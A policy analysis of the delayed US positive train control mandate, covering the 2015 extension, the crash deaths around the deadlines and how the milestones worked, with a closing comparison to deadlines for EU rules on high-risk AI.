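Getting radio spectrum was mainly a problem for commuter railways. The large freight companies had bought spectrum through a consortium, but in April 2015 more than half of the commuter railways still lacked the spectrum they needed. The freight companies, however, had put up about 10,000 radio masts without the required environmental and historical review, and in 2013 the communications regulator asked them to stop building. Railways told GAO that this delayed them by at least a year.

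None of the four largest freight railways named funding as a problem. Commuter railways, mostly public bodies, expected to spend more than $3.5 billion, and some had to choose between the new system and repairing bridges. Congress had authorised $250 million in grants for rail safety technology over five years but initially provided only $50 million. Other programmes brought federal grants for the system to about $650 million by 2015.

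### The extensions to 2018 and 2020

Congress first considered an extension in 2012. A Senate bill would have allowed yearly extensions until the end of 2018 for railways that had made a good-faith effort, and a House bill would have moved the deadline to the end of 2020. Neither became law. The regulator wanted the power to set new dates case by case and to require other safety technology on a line until the full system was ready. It did not ask Congress to move the deadline for everyone.

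By 2015, 27 of the 29 railways that GAO interviewed supported extending the deadline. The freight railways' association argued that the technology was extremely complex and that railways needed more time to install it and test it safely, Progressive Railroading reported. Commuter railways also said they lacked money and radio spectrum.

The railways disagreed about the form of the extension. Fourteen, including all four of the largest freight companies, wanted one new date for everyone. One of those four companies feared that the first railway to finish would be at a disadvantage, because early problems with the system could slow its trains while its competitors ran normally. Nine preferred individual extensions, and some of them warned that a general extension would let others delay the work.

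The effort in Congress to extend the deadline stalled after a passenger train crashed in Philadelphia in May 2015, according to Metro Magazine. That autumn, railways warned that without an extension they would probably have to shut down traffic on major lines, because they faced fines and greater liability for accidents if they kept running. On 29 October, two months before the deadline, Congress moved it to the end of 2018.

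A railway could get up to two more years, but only if by then it had installed all the hardware, obtained its spectrum and trained the necessary staff. It also had to have started using the system on at least part of its network, or met an equivalent test set by the regulator.

### Deaths before and after the original deadline

Sumwalt (2018), chairman of the safety board, told Congress in *The State of Positive Train Control Implementation in the United States* that the system could have prevented 22 accidents since the 2008 law. Those accidents killed 29 people and injured more than 500. The table shows the fatal accidents he described.

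| Accident | Original deadline | Deaths | Injuries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goodwell, Oklahoma, June 2012: two freight trains collided | Before | 3 | Not stated |
| Bronx, New York, December 2013: passenger train derailed | Before | 4 | 61 |
| Philadelphia, May 2015: passenger train derailed on a curve | Before | 8 | 185 |
| DuPont, Washington, December 2017: passenger train derailed on a curve | After | 3 | 70 |
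| Cayce, South Carolina, February 2018: passenger train hit a parked freight train | After | 2 | At least 92 taken for treatment |

At least 15 people therefore died before the original deadline and at least five after it. Sumwalt did not describe the accidents that killed the other nine, so five to 14 people died between that deadline and September 2018.

Only these later deaths could have resulted from the extension. The Philadelphia train entered a curve at 106 miles per hour, more than twice the limit, seven months before any railway had to have the system. The eight deaths in that crash are better evidence that the seven years Congress originally allowed was too long.

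The extension probably did not cause all of the crash deaths that occurred after 2015. Several railways told GAO that they would install the system at the same pace whether or not Congress moved the deadline. If Congress had refused, the railways would have had to stop trains or run them illegally. Stopping the trains would have prevented the crashes, but some passengers would have driven instead. The regulator had warned in 1998 against pushing passengers onto less safe forms of transport.

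The DuPont derailment is the clearest case against the extension. The train was making the first regular passenger trip on a rebuilt route, where the system was not yet working. It took a 30-mile-per-hour curve at 78 miles per hour. The original deadline would have made it illegal to carry passengers there without the system, and the operators could have postponed the opening without cutting any existing service. A new commuter railway in Denver, by contrast, planned to have the system working when it opened.

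At Cayce, the signals were out of service for work that included preparing for positive train control. A switch left in the wrong position sent the passenger train into a siding at 57 miles per hour. Working train control should have stopped the train, but installing it earlier would also have meant switching off the signals for a time. After the crash, the safety board urged the regulator to require the first train past such a switch to go slowly until its crew had checked the position. This needed no new technology. The regulator proposed only a voluntary advisory, which the board classed as unacceptable.

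These crashes account for a small share of rail deaths. The Congressional Research Service counted 7,695 rail deaths in the ten years to February 2016, and 95 per cent of them involved trespassers or collisions at level crossings, which the system is not designed to prevent. It also reported an official estimate that full installation would cost $14 billion. In 2010 the regulator had estimated the safety benefits at $440 million to $674 million over 20 years. Congress might have saved more lives by spending the money elsewhere, but the deaths after 2015 were still preventable.

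### How the railways finished

Before 2015 the regulator had a final deadline but little information about whether each railway would meet it. GAO found that railways often left their problems out of their annual reports, and that none had updated its 2010 plan to show that it would be late. The law discouraged updates because the regulator could not fully approve a plan that ended after the legal deadline. The regulator offered conditional approval in 2012, but still had no revised plans in 2015. It could not fine railways for failing to finish until January 2016, when fines of up to $25,000 per violation per day could begin.

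Railways had to meet conditions to get extra time, and the regulator could check these before the final date. The regulator also published quarterly progress reports and named railways that were "at risk" of missing the 2018 requirements. Shortly before that deadline, five railways still had less than 95 per cent of their hardware installed, according to ISHN. Naming individual railways makes it harder for a company that is behind to go unnoticed in the industry average.

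Progress was still slow in early 2018, when GAO found that as many as two thirds of the 29 commuter railways might miss deadlines or milestones (Transportation Today, *GAO*). That July it seemed that every railway might need the extra two years, mostly for testing. By the end of September 2020, only about 223 miles of route remained, according to the Federal Railroad Administration (2020).

On 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, the regulator announced that the system was operating on all 57,536 miles where the law required it (Federal Railroad Administration (2020)). Railways also reported that their systems worked with one another. Those miles made up about two fifths of the national network, and the law had never applied to the rest.

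It is hard to say how much the milestones helped. In 2015 most of the railways that GAO interviewed expected to be one to five years late, and the last of them finished five years late, so the milestones don't seem to have made the industry faster than it had predicted. But they forced railways to have their equipment in place by 2018, which left two years for testing, and they may have prevented a third extension. The federal government also helped by providing about $2 billion in loans and grants by 2018, mostly to commuter railways.

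### Differences from AI

The EU did not attach interim milestones to its fixed AI dates, and such milestones would be harder to enforce for AI than for railways. The American regulator knew which companies it had to watch, about 40 in all, and could measure their progress by counting locomotives and radios. Nobody has a comparable list of companies that sell high-risk AI, and no simple count shows how close a hiring tool is to treating applicants fairly.

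The harm from a delay is also harder to trace with AI. At DuPont, investigators could read the train's speed from a recorder, compare it with the limit and work out what automatic brakes would have done. A job applicant may not know that software ranked them, and no independent agency routinely investigates wrongful rejections. The people harmed by the AI delay are therefore unlikely to be counted in a similar way, however many there are.

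AI also changes faster than railways do. The technical requirements of 2010 still suited the railways in 2020, so the late equipment was as useful as it would have been on time. An AI standard that takes ten years may describe systems that hardly anyone still sells. But the railways had to take thousands of locomotives out of service to install their equipment, while AI providers can often just change their software, so they should need less time than the railways did once they know what the standard requires.
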